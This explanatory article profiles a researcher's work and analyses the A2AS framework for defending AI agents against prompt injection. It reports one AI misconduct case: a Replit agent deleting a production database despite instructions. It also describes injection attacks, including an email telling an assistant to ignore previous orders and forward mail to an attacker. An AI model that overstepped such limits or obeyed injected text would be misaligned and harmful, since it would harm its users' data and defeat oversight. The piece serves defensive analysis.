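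"Co-authored" is fair as long as readers know how many co-authors there were. Groups of at least 12 experts examined each entry in version 0.9, and there is no known record of which entries Neelou worked on.

AI security had changed quickly since Neelou's comments to NIST. OWASP's list put prompt injection first, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads so that the system follows them. Less than a year earlier, the Adversa Top 10 had no such entry, and the closest was reprogramming. In his 2024 talk, Neelou presented a top ten slightly different from OWASP's. He listed jailbreaks separately, whereas OWASP had treated them as a form of prompt injection, and he left out "overreliance", which means trusting a model's wrong answers. Overreliance usually needs no attacker, so the omission fits what he had told NIST about security.

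The same slides describe him as an "independent researcher and consultant", which suggests that he had left Adversa AI by some point in 2024.

His other documented role at OWASP is as one of the 15 core members selected to help run the project, according to a page that OWASP now marks as out of date. OWASP's *Core Team Member* page listed eight people in December 2026. Neelou was not among them, but neither was Wilson, who was still on the project's board that September, so the page is poor evidence that Neelou had left. When OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of the Top 10 that month, it credited hundreds of unnamed experts. They had checked their ranking against thousands of real incidents, which had not been done for the Adversa list or the 2023 edition.

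## What is A2AS, and how well is it supported?

Neelou was Head of AI Security at Wallarm by the time the company announced A2AS, which TechIntelPro's *Wallarm Leads A2AS Standard for Agentic AI Security* (2025) dates to 29 September 2025. His 2024 slides described him as an independent researcher, so he probably joined in 2024 or 2025. No notice of his appointment has turned up, nor has any evidence of whether he still holds the post in late 2026. Wallarm's later pages about A2AS don't name him, but product pages rarely name staff.

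A2AS is Neelou's main public project from this period. Wallarm's press release announcing the paper, published in MarTech Series, calls him the project's lead, and he is the first of 18 authors on the paper. *A2AS* describes a design for protecting AI agents against prompt injection, the attack at the top of the OWASP list he had worked on.

### Why prompt injection works

When a user asks an AI agent to summarize the week's emails, its language model writes a request to the mail program. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the emails as text, which the model uses to determine its next step. All the text available to the model at that point is its context window, which here contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails.

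Nothing in the context window reliably separates these sources. A model has to work out where each piece of text came from using its wording and layout, and sometimes it gets this wrong. An attacker can write an instruction into an email, a document or a web page and wait for an agent to read it. Neelou and his co-authors argue that this weakness comes from the way language models work and that nobody can fully remove it. This extends the "vulnerable by design" argument he made at Adversa AI.

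In Help Net Security's *A2AS framework targets prompt injection and agentic AI security risks*, Neelou described malicious emails that hijacked Microsoft Copilot agents and exposed whole customer databases, and hidden text in calendar invitations that made Google's Gemini delete events. The article doesn't make clear whether these attacks were crimes or researchers' demonstrations, but either would show that prompt injection works on widely used products.

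### The five controls

A2AS combines five controls, whose initials spell BASIC.

| Control | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior certificates | List the tools, files and commands an agent may use | Code that checks the agent's actions |
| Authenticated prompts | Attach a hash (a short code computed from a text and details such as its origin) so that later changes to the text show up | Code that checks the text |
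| Security boundaries | Put tags around text that comes from users and tools | Code to add the tags, and the model to respect them |
| In-context defenses | Give the model standing instructions to distrust the tagged text | The model's obedience |
| Codified policies | Give the model rules for one particular application | The model's obedience |

The paper illustrates most of them with an email assistant. A user asks it to review all his emails for a weekly report. The mail tool returns 1,337 messages, one of which contains an instruction to ignore previous orders and forward mail to an attacker's address.

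A2AS first computes one hash for the user's request and another for the batch of emails. If someone changes either text afterwards, its hash no longer matches, and the software can reject the text and log the event. This doesn't stop an email that was already malicious when it arrived. In the paper's own example, the malicious email sits inside a block with its own hash. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that the text is what the mail tool returned, but not that it is safe. A Wallarm blog post overstated the protection when it credited authenticated prompts with stopping "injected" messages from influencing an agent.

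The tags around the emails mark them as a tool's output, and the four-line in-context defense explains what the tags mean. It instructs the model to treat all tagged content as untrusted, not to follow instructions from tools or other agents by default, and to prevent prompt injections and other unsafe requests. This works in the example, where the assistant reports the injection, leaves out the email containing it and writes the summary. The wording is a little awkward, though, because the user's request is also tagged, so the model has to carry out a request it has been told to treat as untrusted.

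A codified policy adds rules for this application that bar the assistant from modifying or sending emails and from processing personal information or anything labelled "Confidential". In the paper's example, the assistant skips ten confidential emails. The policy is "codified" in that developers store and test the rules like code, but the model still receives them as text.

If the attacker's wording still gets the model to try to forward the mail, the tags, the defense and the policy have all failed, because each works only if the model follows it. The behavior certificate is the only control left that can stop the message. If it allows reading mail but not sending it, the software blocks the action regardless of the model's output. This is the strongest part of A2AS. Oddly, the paper's example puts the ban on sending in the policy, where it depends on the model, when a developer should put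 it in the certificate.

Certificates also have limits, because many agents need the permissions that an attacker wants to abuse. In a second email example, the assistant can search a customer database and send messages, and an email contains an injected request for the customer list. A certificate can restrict the searches, but the paper relies on a policy that calls for human review to check outside recipients.

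In the paper's invoice case, which is harder still, a hidden instruction makes an agent replace a supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. A read-only certificate stops the agent from scheduling the payment, but the agent can still give the wrong number to someone who will make the payment. The suggested policy is to have a person confirm bank details, but according to the same page, employees can't guarantee such checks at scale.

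### A claim without an experiment

According to the paper, in-context defenses significantly reduce the success rate of attacks without adding delay. The paper reports no experiments, success rates or timings of its own to support this, but it cites other researchers' work on similar defenses.

Neelou and his co-authors are more cautious about the same technique in their review of existing defences. They write that security instructions in prompts can prevent attacks effectively but depend on the model's compliance, which makes consistent protection across different models difficult. That description also fits their own in-context defences. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) later reported tests in which instruction-based defences, like stricter ones, failed against attacks tailored to the agent's situation.

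A convincing test of A2AS would run the same agent with and without it. Some newer models resist injections fairly well without any added defence, so a low attack success rate with A2AS switched on would prove little by itself. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, reports low attack success against the undefended model Qwen3.8-27B on two benchmarks.

The claim about delay is probably close to right but too absolute. According to the paper, A2AS adds tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and processing them takes some time. But a few lines of instructions should add much less delay than running a second model to inspect every input.

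### His case against the alternatives

Wallarm's press release dismisses older guardrails as "too slow, too complex, and too costly". The paper gives reasons for each kind of rival:

- SecAlign retrains a model to refuse injected instructions. Training is expensive, developers have to repeat it as attacks change, and a company that uses someone else's model can't do it at all.
- CaMeL splits the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one, and checks what each step may do. F-secure has the model write a plan, which software inspects before anything runs. In both cases developers have to restructure the application.
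- GenTel-Safe puts a separate detection model in front of the main one, and LlamaFirewall combines several detectors. The extra models add delay.

These complaints are reasonable, and the one about retraining matters to any company that gets its model from a supplier, but they are mostly about convenience. The paper calls designs that isolate untrusted text "theoretically robust", and a bank whose agent can move money might accept a slower system that resists attacks better. The paper also measures none of the drawbacks it describes, and it counts extra tokens against the rivals but later lists them as a limitation of A2AS too.

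Behavior certificates are not the first way to declare and enforce what agents may do, although the press release calls them the industry's "first mechanism" for this. The paper's review of earlier work describes Progent, which applies access rules whenever an agent calls a tool, and AgentSpec, which intercepts an agent's actions and enforces rules on them. Neelou and his co-authors object that Progent covers only tool calls and that AgentSpec is aimed at business logic. Certificates may well be broader, since they also cover files and other system resources. Tags and security instructions also have clear predecessors, which the paper credits. A2AS mainly combines these techniques and gives them a common format.

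### HTTPS and "the only" layer

Neelou told Help Net Security that A2AS is "universal and lightweight", like HTTPS, and that it should be "the first and often the only AI security layer" developers need. But three of the five A2AS controls depend on the model, which an attacker can persuade to ignore them with clever wording. HTTPS doesn't have this weakness because it uses cryptography to protect traffic between a browser and a website.

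The comparison with HTTPS fits authenticated prompts better, but it also weakens the case for A2AS. HTTPS lets a browser confirm which site it has reached and that nobody altered the page on the way, but a fraudulent site can use HTTPS too. Similarly, a malicious email can pass through A2AS with a valid hash.

The paper's list of limitations also sits badly with the idea of a single sufficient layer. Apart from the extra tokens, it gives four:

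- Different models may interpret the same instructions differently or follow them only in part.
- Small models may lack the reasoning to apply them.
- A badly written certificate or policy can create a false sense of security.
- The rules are written for text, so some attacks through other media, such as images, could get past them.

Neelou and his co-authors call these "operational factors" rather than flaws, and say that the controls back one another up. A certificate does back up the other controls, but the three text-based controls are poor backups for each other, because an attack that gets a model to ignore one instruction may well get it to ignore the rest.

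Neelou gives the example of an AI agent at the coding company Replit that deleted a live production database despite explicit instructions not to touch production systems. His account mentions no attacker. He said A2AS could have mitigated the incident through certificates, boundaries and required approvals. The certificate is the persuasive part of that answer, because instructions had already failed to stop the agent.

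IBM's *Establishing runtime security for agentic AI* repeats the HTTPS comparison with approval, but treats A2AS as one layer among several. It also recommends login checks, credentials that expire after each session, protection for the agent's memory, and a request to the user's phone before any high-risk action. These measures would still help if the model stopped following its instructions.

### Eighteen authors, one committed company

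Google and Salesforce each employed two of the authors, and AWS, ByteDance, Cisco, Elastic, JPMorganChase and Meta employed one each. Neelou came from Wallarm, as did its founder and chief executive, Ivan Novikov. Three more gave only OWASP as their affiliation, and the last three are listed under "Other". Several had relevant experience. Vineeth Sai Narajala and Idan Habler, for example, had published on the security of the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other.

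None of this amounts to an endorsement by the large companies. The paper contains no statement from any employer, and Wallarm's press release accurately refers to "researchers from" the firms. None of the eight outside companies is known to have announced that it backs or uses A2AS. The project's own publicity, however, describes A2AS as led by "experts from big tech and security companies", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for corporate support. Wallarm does back A2AS. It announced the paper, says it is "spearheading" adoption, and sells a product that uses the certificates.

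### Code and adoption in 2026

The paper promised a series of publications. In the near term, the team planned to build A2AS into common tools for developing agents, research certificate formats, and benchmark how well A2AS protects the context window. The certificate format had reached version 0.1.2 by January 2026. No second paper or benchmark has turned up. A Python package named *A2AS* is available for download, but its source archive is about 1.4 kilobytes, almost certainly too small to hold the five modules the paper describes. The download page doesn't show whether Neelou's team published it.

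The most visible activity in 2026 was an effort to add certificates to other people's projects. On 26 January, the account a2as-team (2026) offered a certificate to DiffGraph-CLI, a tool that analyses code changes, in *Add A2AS Certificate*. The account said the A2AS registry already listed the project as certified, so a listing doesn't show that a developer has adopted the standard. The certificate changed no code, and without other software to enforce it, such a file only describes the agent and can't block anything.

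The descriptions weren't always accurate. An automated reviewer found that DiffGraph-CLI's certificate gave the wrong location for four components and departed from A2AS's own format. On a second *Add A2AS Certificate* request from a2as-team, in February, an automated reviewer found that the certified agent pasted file contents straight into its prompt, which left it open to prompt injection. That reviewer also wrongly objected that the certificate's date was in the future, so its comments should be read with some care, but its comment on prompt injection quotes the instruction that causes the problem. Copies of both requests show them still open.

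At least one developer was pleased to receive an A2AS certificate. Lin's *Security Declaration for AI Agents* describes the certificate, which covers an assistant that runs on the messaging app LINE. It lists two permitted tools, one for the weather and one for the time, so monitoring software could spot an attempt to delete a database. The certificate is also tied to one exact version of the code. This prevents an old certificate from being used for a changed agent, but it means each significant change requires a new certificate. Other security vendors have also taken an interest, including AccuKnox, which presents the framework in an e-book, *Zero Trust Agentic AI Security*. Neither IBM nor AccuKnox offers results from a deployment.

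Wallarm's product is the clearest example of working software. According to Wallarm's *Behavior Cert*, the system watches an agent and drafts a certificate from its recent behaviour, which a person must then review and sign. This saves work, but if the agent already does something unsafe, the draft may include that behaviour, and the reviewer has to notice it. After signing, the product compares the agent's actions with the certificate and reports any departure as a "finding".

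This is weaker than the control in the paper. Wallarm's documentation describes an alert when an agent departs from its certificate, although its blog post says, "If it's not certified, it doesn't happen." A departure leads to a proposed enforcement rule only if the customer has switched on the policy feature, and by then the email assistant may already have forwarded the mail. AI Hypervisor, the product that carries the certificates, works only on Amazon's AWS cloud, according to Wallarm's *Agentic AI Protection*.
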